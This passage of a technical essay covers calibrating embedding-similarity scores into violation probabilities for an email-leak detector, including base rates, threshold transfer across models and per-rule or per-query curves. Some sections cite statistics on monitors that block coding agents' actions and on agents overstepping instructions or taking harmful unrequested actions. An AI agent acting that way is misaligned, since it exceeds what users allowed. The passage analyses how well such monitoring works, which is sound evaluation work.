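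The assumption is safest when the operator caused the difference in base rate by taking random leaks and random permitted emails from the same mail and mixing them half and half. It is riskier when the base rate changes by itself. For example, a training course might stop careless leaks but not deliberate, reworded ones. The base rate would fall and the remaining leaks would have lower cosines, but the formula would correct only for the lower base rate.

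The correction also carries over any error in the likelihood ratio. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that such an error stays the same size in log-odds, while the error in the probability can grow or shrink. If the map implies a likelihood ratio of 18 when the true value is 9, the email gets 95% instead of 90% on balanced data, which looks like a small mistake. At a base rate of 1%, it gets 15% instead of 8.3%, so a company with a threshold of 10% holds an email it should have sent.

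### How balanced benchmarks and ECE hide the problem

An alert also has a likelihood ratio, which is the detector's recall divided by its false-positive rate. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misbehaving agents, computes precision at its test set's violation rate of 8.1%, which it describes as realistic. Its best detector, a language model that judges the agent's steps, has a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. Another detector, StaticGuard, has a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 78%. Neither uses cosines, but the arithmetic is the same for any detector. The other columns follow from Bayes' rule.

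| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% | at 8.1% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judge | 17 | 94% | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |
| StaticGuard | 1.1 | 52% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

On a balanced benchmark, where half the cases are violations, 94% of the judge's alerts would be correct. If only one case in a thousand were a violation, about 98% of the alerts would be false alarms.

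An operator can detect an uncorrected map by averaging the probabilities it assigns to real mail. In the example with normal distributions, the map fitted to balanced data would give an average of about 23%, although only 1% of outgoing emails are leaks.

Errors that affect only the highest scores are harder to notice, because the few emails with those scores barely count towards ECE. Suppose 100 of 100,000 emails are leaks. A map gives 200 emails a probability of 0.50, although only 50 of them are leaks, and is exactly right about the rest. It overstates the risk by a factor of two for every email the agent is likely to hold, yet its ECE is 0.0005. A map that gives every email a probability of zero has an ECE of only 0.001.

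*Labels in Extremes* (2024) found this effect in a classifier with a very large set of mostly rare labels. Over all labels, the ECE was 0.05, which suggests almost perfect calibration. Counting only the five highest-scoring labels for each document raised it to 9.25. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) proposes a reweighted ECE for imbalanced data. For a detector, comparing predicted and observed violations among the flagged emails is simpler. In this example, there are 100 predicted and 50 observed.

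### How speaker verification separates the score from the prior

Engineers who build speaker verification systems have long calibrated cosine scores in this way. Their systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, often by comparing one embedding per recording. *Investigation of Different Calibration Methods for Deep Speaker Embedding based Verification Systems* (2022) describes the raw scores as poorly calibrated or not calibrated at all, whether they come from cosines or from PLDA, a statistical model of how voices vary. The usual remedy turns a score s into a log-likelihood ratio:

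ℓ = As + B

*A comparison of linear and non-linear calibrations for speaker recognition* (2014) defines this quantity as the log of the ratio of the score's probability if the speaker is the same to its probability if the speakers differ. A bank and a police laboratory can then use the same ℓ with different prior probabilities π. Each computes its own prior log-odds, τ = ln(π / (1 − π)), and applies the logistic function to ℓ + τ to get a probability.

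To fit A and B, Brümmer and Doddington (2013), in *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules*, average the loss separately over same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. With log loss, the quantity to minimise is

−(π/T) Σ ln qᵢ − ((1 − π)/N) Σ ln(1 − qᵢ)

where q is the probability from the current A and B, the first sum covers the T same-speaker pairs and the second covers the N others. The weights replace the proportions in the database with a prior that the engineer chooses.

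Brümmer and Doddington tested calibration of PLDA scores at log-likelihood ratios of 4.59 and 6.91, which are likelihood ratios of about 99 and 1,000. An email would need the same ratios to reach a 50% probability of violation at base rates of 1% and 0.1%, respectively. The straight line could not fit the whole range of scores. Ordinary logistic regression fitted better at low thresholds but worse at these high ones, where loss functions that give high thresholds more weight did better. A detector for rare violations faces the same trade-off, although Brümmer and Doddington warn that their result may not hold for small calibration sets.

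They had about 120 million scores for calibration, from recordings of 2,019 speakers. Labels are easy to get in this field because whoever makes a recording usually knows who is speaking, so every pair of recordings can be labeled as same-speaker or different-speaker. MathWorks' *i-vector Score Calibration*, a software tutorial, scores every recording against every other and fits Platt and isotonic curves to cosines that range from about 0.64 to 1. With ten speakers and 200 recordings each, this would produce nearly two million pairs, about 10% of them from the same speaker. The pairs overlap, so they hold less information than two million independent cases, but they include plenty of same-speaker and different-speaker examples.

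The label for a pair of recordings is also stable, because a policy change can't affect whether they come from the same person. A company's officer has to judge each email individually, and a new data-sharing agreement can change whether an email counts as a violation. Comparing 25 known leaks with one another gives 300 pairs, but they all come from the same 25 leaks.

Calibration can still fail when the data changes. *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (2021) reports that calibration usually works when each class has a score distribution similar to the one in the calibration data, but that mismatched data can leave scores severely miscalibrated.

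### Estimating the base rate

The simplest way to estimate the base rate is to label a random sample, but the estimate is imprecise when violations are rare. If the officer labels 10,000 random emails and finds ten leaks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The probability that an email with a likelihood ratio of 9 is a leak is then between 0.4% and 1.6%. Finding no leaks among 3,000 emails shows only that the base rate is probably below 0.1%.

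*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method, used daily at Pinterest, for estimating the share of views that go to violating content. The method samples popular and suspicious items more often. Like the officer who reads only 2% of the unflagged emails, it weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For the same number of labels, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

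Relying too heavily on the suspicion score when sampling makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected received enormous weights when they were. In a company's mail, the reworded email would be one of those items.

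Labelling errors are a bigger obstacle than sampling when violations are rare. If a labeller has recall r and false-positive rate f, the measured rate is

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 0.1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of just 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, and about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction solves the equation for the true rate:

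true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This works only if the operator knows f precisely. With a measured rate of 0.19%, an f of 0.05% gives a corrected rate of 0.16%, while an f of 0.15% gives 0.04%. Dobi and colleagues therefore check their labeller on many permitted items. They also found that its false positives were usually borderline content and rarely harmless, so part of the measured rate depends on how reviewers settle disputes.

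A third method needs no new labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) builds on an algorithm by Saerens and colleagues. The algorithm starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every email's probability to match it, takes the average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The method requires calibrated probabilities and label shift, and it is unreliable when violations are rare. Suppose 0.2% of permitted emails quote the company's rule and the calibration set contains none of them. The algorithm could count most of these emails as leaks, and at a base rate of 0.1% they would outnumber the real leaks.

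Scores can still give useful totals if fresh labels keep the mapping from scores to probabilities up to date. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that divides classifier scores into bins, estimates the share of each content category within every bin from a recurring stream of labels, and applies those shares to all traffic. Across about 300 checks, its 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. It was less accurate at measuring the effect of a filter that removed high-scoring items. For one category, it estimated a 27% reduction, while direct labelling found 19%. These results are averages over huge numbers of views, so they are weak evidence about the probability that any single item violates policy.

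### Violation rates in moderation and agent traffic

The best public figures on violation rates come from social media. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07 to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at 0.20 to 0.21%. These figures measure views rather than posts, and Meta removes many violations before anyone sees them, so the rate among the new posts a filter screens may be quite different.

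The rates also change over time. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a rate of 0.06 to 0.07% for violent content at the end of 2024, about a third of the 2026 figure. For a post with a likelihood ratio of 9, this increase raises the probability of a violation from about 0.6% in 2024 to 1.8% in 2026.

Some changes in reported prevalence come from changes in how it is measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributes an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement, not an increase in views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes several further rises largely to changes such as better reviewer training. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company now uses AI to help measure prevalence, and its next reports will reflect this. That could shift the figures again.

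There is much less evidence on agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The model blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions for measuring recall, because an agent had to attempt something dangerous and a person had to notice and record it. The model missed 17% of these cases. They come from a separate, hand-picked collection, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give the base rate of violations.

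Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Both percentages cover only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, so the rate across all sessions is presumably much lower. The article also cites one customer's block rate, about 10% of sessions, as evidence that the system is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of a false alarm.

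Counting the actions that users refuse is no better. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and when Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. This count would therefore miss most violations and include harmless actions that someone didn't want.

An operator who doesn't know the base rate can still give the likelihood ratio and show the probability over a range of plausible base rates. From Anthropic's figures, a block has a likelihood ratio of about 83/0.4, or 208. A blocked action would have a 68% chance of being a violation if one action in a hundred were a violation, 17% if one in a thousand were, and 2% if one in ten thousand were.

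## Whether a threshold or curve carries over to another model or dataset

Within a year of fitting a curve to its outgoing mail, a company may switch to a newer embedding model, open an office whose staff write different emails, or sign an agreement that permits transfers it used to forbid. The probability that the curve estimates depends on the base rate of violations and on how cosine scores are distributed among violations and among permitted emails, and these events affect different factors.

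### A new model, new inputs or a new label

A new embedding model changes the score s and therefore both densities, but not the emails, their labels or the base rate. In the earlier example, permitted emails average 0.60 and leaks 0.70, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal numbers of each, the curve has a slope of 40 and a midpoint of 0.65. Suppose the new model changes each cosine s to 0.75 + 0.25s, which keeps the emails in the same order. Permitted emails now average 0.90, and the old curve gives an email with that cosine a probability above 0.9999 of being a leak. The correct curve for the new model has a slope of 160 and a midpoint of 0.9125.

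If the model and the rule stay the same but the inputs come from a new population, the base rate, the densities or both change. If only the base rate changes, shifting the curve sideways corrects it. But if the new office often quotes the company's rule in harmless mail, the average cosine for permitted emails might be 0.66 instead of 0.60. The correct probability of a violation at a cosine of 0.70 would then fall from 0.88 to 0.58. Shifting the curve sideways can't correct this, because the correct slope would also fall, from 40 to 16.

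Changing the definition of a violation changes which emails count but not their cosines. If half of the leaks at each cosine went to one firm, and the company then signs a data-sharing agreement that permits those emails, the probability of a violation at 0.70 falls from 0.88 to 0.44. The distribution of scores stays the same, so an operator who monitors only the scores will not notice.

### Six models and one threshold

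Tacheny, who fitted three increasing maps to each of six embedding models, also tested whether one threshold works for all six. He used the STS Benchmark, in which people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The six models rank the test pairs almost equally well, and their rank correlations with the human ratings range from 0.813 to 0.864. But the same cosine can correspond to very different ratings depending on the model. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 have a mean human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another.

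In the table, precision is the share of accepted pairs that people rated 0.8 or higher. Among all test pairs, that share is 24.5%. The last two columns show the error on the STR-2022 dataset, which Tacheny did not use for fitting.

| Model | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, Platt curve | ECE on STR-2022, raw | ECE on STR-2022, Platt curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
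| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% | 0.046 | 0.140 |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% | 0.046 | 0.137 |
| BGE-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| E5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| GTE-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% | 0.357 | 0.083 |

After Tacheny fitted a map for each model, a threshold of 0.8 on the calibrated scores gave a precision between 78.9% and 85.9% for every model and every map. The average gap between two models' scores for the same sentence pair fell from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. No increasing map can remove the gap entirely, because any two models disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8.0% to 14.8% of cases. After switching models, a company can therefore restore the scale of its scores, but some emails near the threshold will still be classified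 differently.

The calibrated values did not carry over to other ratings. Tacheny applied the same maps to SICK-R, in which people rated how related two sentences are, and to STR-2022, in which they repeatedly picked the most and least related of four pairs. The ECE was at most 0.039 on the benchmark's own test pairs, but between 0.064 and 0.140 on these datasets. For the three models whose raw cosines were already close to human ratings, calibration increased the error on both datasets. The six models' calibrated scores remained comparable with one another, with an average gap of 0.074 to 0.085, because they were too low for every model.

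Tacheny suspects the rating instructions are the cause, since two sentences can be related without saying the same thing. But the sentences changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new inputs from that of the new label.

All these maps estimate a mean human rating, which is not the probability of an event. Suppose a hundred pairs have a calibrated score of 0.5. People may have rated all of them 0.5, or half of them 0 and the other half 1. The mean is 0.5 either way, but the share rated 0.8 or higher is 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

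*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) used the STS Benchmark to interpret cosines from all-MiniLM-L6, then applied that interpretation to threads from a simulated forum. Benchmark pairs with cosines between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median rating of 0.60, which the benchmark defines as roughly equivalent with important differences. This interpretation may not hold for the forum threads, because Tacheny found that the same model's calibrated ECE rose from about 0.025 on the benchmark to about 0.137 on STR-2022.

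### Swapping the model in a working system

A semantic cache stores a language model's answers and reuses one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu, 2026) tested such a cache with all-MiniLM-L6 and a cosine threshold of 0.55, then switched to GTE-base without changing the threshold. Random pairs of queries average 0.69 to 0.76 under GTE-base, so the cache treated every query as a match and reported a 100% hit rate. After a similar switch, a detector that compares emails with known leaks would flag all mail, and someone would quickly notice. A drift guard that raises an alert when similarity falls below a threshold would instead go silent, which is harder to notice because the lack of alerts could be taken to mean there is no drift.

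Kulkarni and colleagues then chose a threshold for GTE-base by matching quantiles. They picked the value at the same point in its distribution of similarities as 0.55 is in that of all-MiniLM-L6. This method needs no labels and gave a threshold of 0.85. The cache worked again, but with one typical setting the hit rate rose from 57.0% to 76.0% on chatbot prompts and fell from 60.0% to 55.4% on questions from Quora.

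Matching quantiles also reproduces a bad threshold. With the original model, a small language model classified only 2% to 4% of sampled hits on these two datasets as valid reuses. Nobody checked these classifications against human labels, but such a low rate suggests that the original threshold of 0.55 was a poor choice. Kulkarni and colleagues advise choosing the threshold on separate, human-labelled data.

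Adding a constant to the old threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because the difference between two models' scores varies from pair to pair. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 18,785 pairs of English idiom definitions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The Qwen3 cosines were 0.11 higher on average, but the difference was 0.01 or less for a tenth of the pairs and 0.21 or more for another tenth. A threshold of 0.766 kept 4,125 pairs with the OpenAI model and 10,583 with the Qwen3 model. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), which looks for copied program code, sets a separate threshold for each model and reports a 1.73-fold spread in those thresholds.

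The exemplars need new embeddings too, because vectors from different models are not comparable. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes a learned mapping between old and new vectors that lets operators of a large database postpone re-embedding it. In a test with two very different models, searches that mixed their vectors achieved 21% of the recall of a full re-embedding, and the mapping raised this to 72%. With more similar models, the mapping achieved 99%. Recall measures which items a search returns, so these figures don't show whether the cosines keep their values. The mapping is of little use for a detector with a few hundred exemplars, which can be re-embedded in minutes.

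### Different queries, text lengths and languages

A threshold that works on one dataset can fail on another even if the model stays the same. At a cosine threshold of 0.80, the cache in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) had an error rate of 11.4% on chatbot prompts and 34.3% on search queries, which are short and easy to confuse with one another. The base rate, which here is the share of true matches in the data, can account for part of such a difference. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) notes that the threshold with the best precision depends on this share.

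Kulkarni and colleagues found that the closest matches in one dataset had higher cosines than those in another but were less often valid. Among the closest tenth of matches between chatbot prompts, the typical cosine was about 0.95 and the judge accepted 8.9% as valid. Among the closest tenth between Quora questions, the typical cosine was about 0.83 and the judge accepted 16.2%. The base rate does not explain this difference, because the overall share of valid matches was similar in the two datasets. The likely cause is that many chatbot prompts share a long template and differ only in the text inside it. Company mail with standard letters, signatures and disclaimers could have the same problem.

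In *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) doubt that their threshold carries over. Their system passes each prompt through three language model agents that try to neutralise injected instructions. Each agent reuses a stored response if the all-MiniLM-L6 embeddings of its new input and an earlier one have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. The threshold therefore controls when responses are reused, while other parts of the system detect attacks.

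Gosmar and Dahl found their threshold of 0.87 by trial and evaluated it on 301 synthetic attack prompts. Below 0.80, the cache treated different prompts as matches, and above 0.90 it matched little except near copies. They warn that the value may not suit other domains, prompts or embedding models. Even within their own system, the first agent reused 14.3% of responses and the third reused 57.5%, because the text becomes more standardised as it moves from agent to agent.

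Text length can also change the baseline. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 long Reddit comments to various lengths. Under BGE-base, the average cosine between different comments rose from 0.452 with the first 10 words to 0.612 with the first 150. Under all-mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. With answers from Stack Exchange, the BGE-base average also barely changed with length, so an operator cannot predict the effect from the choice of model alone.

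*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested one model and found no effect of length strong enough to matter. But it compared paragraphs with their own paraphrases. Liu and Shu compared unrelated comments, which is closer to comparing a rule with a harmless email. However, they cut both texts to the same length, and a detector often compares a short rule with emails of any length. The company can measure the effect directly by checking whether long harmless emails cause more false alarms than short ones.

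A threshold set on English text may not carry over to other languages, because a translation can have a low cosine similarity to its original. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports average cosines between English texts and their machine translations. Under the bge-m3 model, they were 0.797 for Malay, 0.692 for Chinese and 0.641 for Tamil. Under embed-v4.0, the Tamil average was 0.351. A threshold of 0.7 with bge-m3 and English exemplars would catch a typical Malay translation of a known violation but miss a typical Tamil one.

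*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) corrects for this by rescaling the cosine c separately for each pair of languages:

c′ = (c − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the average cosine of unrelated sentences in the two languages, and the ceiling is a high percentile of the cosines between sentences and their translations. Results below 0 or above 1 are clipped to that range. If English and Tamil have a floor of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.65, a cosine of 0.56 becomes 0.8. The method needs translations but no labelled violations. But it aligns only the ends of the scale, so a value in the middle may not mean the same for every pair of languages. A company would still have to check its curve on labelled mail in each language.

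### Adding exemplars

Operators probably add exemplars more often than they replace the model. If the score is an email's largest cosine with any exemplar, adding exemplars changes it too. Suppose a harmless email's cosines with the exemplars are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 50 cosines is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.71, and the largest of 500 is 3.04 standard deviations above it, or about 0.75.

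That small rise has a large effect on false alarms. If a single comparison exceeds the threshold with probability q, at least one of N independent comparisons exceeds it with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

A threshold with a false-positive rate of 5% at 50 exemplars has a q of about 0.001. At 500 exemplars, the same threshold flags 40% of harmless emails. The operator would have to raise the threshold by about 0.03 to bring the rate back to 5%.

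*The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured how false alarms increase with the number of stored messages, using simulations of an assistant that reminds users of things they said earlier. A cosine threshold that caused 5% false alarms with 8 stored messages caused 87% with 2,048. The formula for independent comparisons predicts almost 100%, which is somewhat too high. After the cosines were rescaled for each new message, the average highest score grew roughly in line with the square root of ln N, where N is the number of stored messages, so each tenfold increase in N adds a little less than the one before. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found a similar pattern in face searches, where the average similarity of the best wrong match rose from 0.181 with 500 images to 0.406 with 24,000.

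Resetting the threshold fixes the false alarms but can cause more misses. When Chen and Wang adjusted it at each store size to keep false alarms near 5%, the share of relevant messages the assistant found fell from 71% to 8% as the store grew. Each store in their simulations had only one relevant message, so every other message added noise. In a detector, new exemplars can also cover kinds of leak that the old ones missed. A longer list of exemplars helps if it raises the scores of leaks more than those of harmless mail. Near copies of existing exemplars are unlikely to change either much.

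The threshold also failed to carry over to another kind of message. Chen and Wang had set it for 5% false alarms on benchmark questions with 8 stored messages, but it triggered reminders on 25% of the messages that open a conversation, with about 16 stored. By the formula, doubling the number of stored messages should have raised the rate only to about 10%. Some of the reminders may have been useful, so the excess may not all be false alarms.

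### What to refit after each change

The cost of a repair depends mainly on whether it requires new labels.

| Change | What the company can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New embedding model, or a new instruction before the text | labelled emails | re-embed the exemplars and labelled emails, refit the curve |
| More or fewer exemplars | labelled emails and their embeddings | recompute each email's maximum, refit the curve |
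| New base rate only | slope of the curve | shift the offset |
| New kinds of mail, or a new language | embedding model and exemplars | label a random sample of the new mail, refit the curve |
| New rule, or new labelling instructions | emails and their embeddings | relabel the emails, refit the curve |

A company that holds every email with at least a 10% chance of being a leak can keep the 10% threshold after any of these changes, but it has to use the new curve to find the matching cosine.

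Switching models takes little work only if the company has kept the text of its labelled emails as well as their cosines. If the company adds known leaks to the exemplars, it has to remove them from the calibration set. Rewriting a rule that also serves as an exemplar changes both the scores and the labels, so the company has to recompute the cosines and relabel the emails.

New kinds of mail require the most work of any change, because the officer has to find and label new leaks. Testing on old examples can't replace this work. Frias's logistic regression fell to near chance on separately written texts, and Xiao's stricter threshold also failed on new templates. If the new mail contains too few leaks to refit both parameters of a Platt curve, the company can keep the slope and refit only the offset. This corrects the average probability but can leave large errors for individual emails. In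 the example of the new office that often quotes the rule, the slope would stay at 40 when it should be 16, so the emails with the highest cosines would still get probabilities that are too high.

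## Whether one curve can serve every query and every rule

Most companies have more than one rule. Fitting a single curve to the labelled emails for all of them helps when labels are scarce, but the resulting probability can be right on average while being too high for some rules and too low for the rest.

### Two rules with the same cosine

Suppose the company also forbids staff to reveal the launch date of an unannounced product. Staff discuss customer records in harmless emails every day, so many permitted emails score high against the rule on records. Few people write about a launch date without revealing it. For each rule, the officer has labelled 100 emails whose cosine similarity to the rule is 0.8.

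| Rule | Emails at a cosine of 0.8 | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Launch dates | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Both together | 200 | 100 | 50% |

A map fitted to all 200 emails gives each of them a probability of 50%. Half of them are violations, so the map is calibrated on average. Calibration within groups is stricter, because the probability has to match the observed share under each rule r separately:

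P(Y = 1 | g(S) = p, rule = r) = p

A map that is calibrated within every group is also calibrated on average, since combining groups that each have a violation share of p gives a share of p. The converse is false, because the pooled map's reliability diagram looks perfect at 50% even though the map is wrong by 30 percentage points for every email.

These errors lead to worse decisions. If a false alarm is a loss of 3 and a missed violation is a loss of 7, the company should hold emails whose probability of violation is above 0.3. With the pooled map, it holds all 200 emails, and the 100 false alarms add up to a loss of 300. With a separate map for each rule, it holds only the launch-date emails, and the 20 false alarms and 20 missed violations add up to a loss of 200.

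The pooled map also depends on the mix of emails. If three times as many emails scored this close to the launch-date rule, 260 of the 400 emails at this cosine would be violations, or 65%. The pooled map would then need refitting, even though the violation rate at this cosine had not changed for either rule.

Using a separate curve for each rule can also improve the ranking. A single increasing curve keeps all emails in order of cosine, but with two curves a launch-date email at 0.75 can rank above a customer-records email at 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier result that calibration cannot add discrimination, because separate curves use the rule as a second input. At a cosine of 0.8, adding that input lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16.

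### Why embedding search has no natural cutoff

Search engines have the same problem with queries in place of rules. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it in Walmart's product search. A keyword search returns only items that contain the query's words, but an embedding search returns the K nearest items, even if they are poor matches. If only one product is relevant, at least K − 1 of the results are irrelevant.

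A fixed cosine cutoff doesn't solve this, because contrastive training doesn't determine the overall level of the cosines. That level can differ from query to query, so a cosine of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for two queries.

Rossi and colleagues' solution, the Cosine Adapter, is a small neural network that reads the query's embedding and outputs the parameters of a curve for that query. In its most flexible form, the curve for a cosine s is

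F(s) = a · sgn(s) · |s|ᵏ + b,  p = 1 / (1 + exp(−F(s)))

where sgn(s) is the sign of s and the network chooses a, b and k. With k = 1, this is Platt scaling with a separate slope and offset for each query. The network learns from labelled pairs of queries and documents while the embedding model stays fixed. It runs once per query, so it adds little computing time.

Rossi and colleagues compared raw cosines with adapted scores on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and text passages, using 6,980 queries and 1,000 retrieved passages for each. For each type of score, they applied a single threshold to all queries, chosen to keep 95% of the relevant passages. The threshold removed 65% of all passages with raw cosines and 85% with adapted scores. For the query "how much does right at home pay", which had one relevant passage among the top ten, the raw threshold kept 366 passages and the adapted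 one kept 8.

On Walmart's data, precision at the same recall rose from 52% to 62% with one embedding model and from 57% to 64% with another. In live use, human raters found 5.3% higher precision among the top five products for affected queries. A separate test detected no change in orders. Queries that lost relevant products often contained rare brand names, numbers or misspellings.

This is good evidence that a query-specific curve makes a shared threshold work better, but weaker evidence that the curve produces calibrated probabilities, because the study does not report calibration error. The Walmart labels also counted a substitute product as 0.5, so the output partly measures how relevant a product is.

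A simpler correction, which needs no labels, divides each cosine by the highest one for the same query. It achieved most of the adapter's gain on MS MARCO but made results worse for one of the two Walmart models. In a detector, it would give the top-scoring email under each rule a score of 1, even if nobody had broken that rule. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) also needs no labels, and sets a cutoff where a query's sorted scores settle into a tail of noise. It also assumes that something at the top of the list is relevant.

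### Later work on query-specific cutoffs

A query-specific curve can do worse than a single threshold. Posokhov, Masliukhin and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance Scores Calibration for Ranked List Truncation via TMP Adapter*, compared the two on three datasets, along with their own adapter. The table gives each method's F1 score with Spice, a small embedding model, as a percentage of the best F1 the ranked lists allow.

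| Dataset | Training queries | One threshold | Cosine Adapter | TMP Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance) | 5,500 | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 2,600 | 54% | 60% | 65% |
| Robust04 (news) | 150 | 64% | 57% | 67% |

The Cosine Adapter also performed slightly worse than the single threshold on Robust04 with a much larger embedding model. The small number of training queries is a plausible cause, although the datasets differ in other ways. A company with 150 rules would have a similarly small number of examples to train on.

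The TMP Adapter did better partly because its training penalises scores near the cutoff, which pushes them away from it. This makes the threshold more stable but is a poor way to get probabilities, since an item with a 50% chance of being relevant should score 0.5. Posokhov and colleagues report that their adapter performs poorly outside the domain it was trained on and needs many labelled pairs.

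*Beyond Ranking* (2026) calibrates the scores, then uses the probabilities to choose, for each query, the list length with the highest expected F1. For one model, this gave an F1 of 0.638, compared with 0.630 for a tuned probability threshold and 0.506 for always returning ten documents. The best possible lengths would have given 0.778. The method matched or beat the tuned threshold for five of seven models, so calibrated probabilities can replace a tuned threshold fairly well.

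More training data may not make a fixed cutoff work. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* found that the performance lost by using a fixed cutoff in semantic caches depended on the training objective rather than the amount of data. Only changing the objective or rescaling each score relative to the other candidates reduced that loss.

### How vCache fits a curve for each stored prompt

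The semantic cache in *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea furthest by learning a separate curve for every stored prompt while it runs. The operator sets only a permitted error rate d. Each new prompt goes through five steps.

1. The cache embeds the prompt and finds the most similar stored prompt, at similarity s.
2. It fits an S-curve with slope γ and midpoint t, 1/(1 + exp(−γ(s − t))), to that stored prompt's own history, a list of past similarities with a label for whether the stored answer was right.
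3. It replaces t with a less favourable value from a confidence band, which gives a cautious estimate p of the chance that the stored answer is right.
4. It draws a random number to decide whether to serve the stored answer or ask the language model for a new one, which the paper calls exploring.
5. If it explores, it compares the new answer with the stored one and adds the result to the stored prompt's history.

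The error target determines how often the cache must explore. A new answer from the model counts as correct by definition. If the cache explores with probability e, the chance of a correct answer is e + (1 − e)p. This has to be at least 1 − d, so

e ≥ ((1 − d) − p) / (1 − p)

With d = 0.05 and p = 0.8, this is 0.15/0.20, so the cache must explore 75% of the time. At p = 0.9 it must explore half the time, and when p is 0.95 or higher it doesn't need to explore.

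The permitted error rate is a share of all prompts, including those the model answers. Of 100 prompts with p = 0.8, the model answers 75 and the cache answers 25, 5 of them incorrectly. That is 5% of all prompts but 20% of the answers from the cache.

Schroeder and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks:

- 60,000 chatbot prompts;
- 45,000 classification prompts;
- 150,000 web searches;
- a mixture of 27,500 chatbot and classification prompts.

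On the classification prompts, mean similarity was almost the same for right and wrong stored answers (0.84 and 0.85). The best threshold for individual stored prompts ranged from 0.71 to 1.0. A single curve for all of them would have barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The most useful comparison for a detector is between one learned curve for the whole cache and a separate curve for each stored prompt. These are the results on the chatbot prompts.

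| Method | Setting | Prompts answered from the cache | Wrong answers, as a share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | similarity of 0.99 | 37% | 2.5% |
| One curve for the whole cache | d = 0.03 | 26% | 2.5% |
| One curve for the whole cache | d = 0.05 | 45% | 4.3% |
| One curve per stored prompt | d = 0.02 | 41% | 0.5% |
| One curve per stored prompt | d = 0.05 | 54% | 2.0% |

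Separate curves produced far fewer errors at a similar hit rate (the share of prompts answered from the cache). The pooled curve also stayed within its error target, but required much more exploration.

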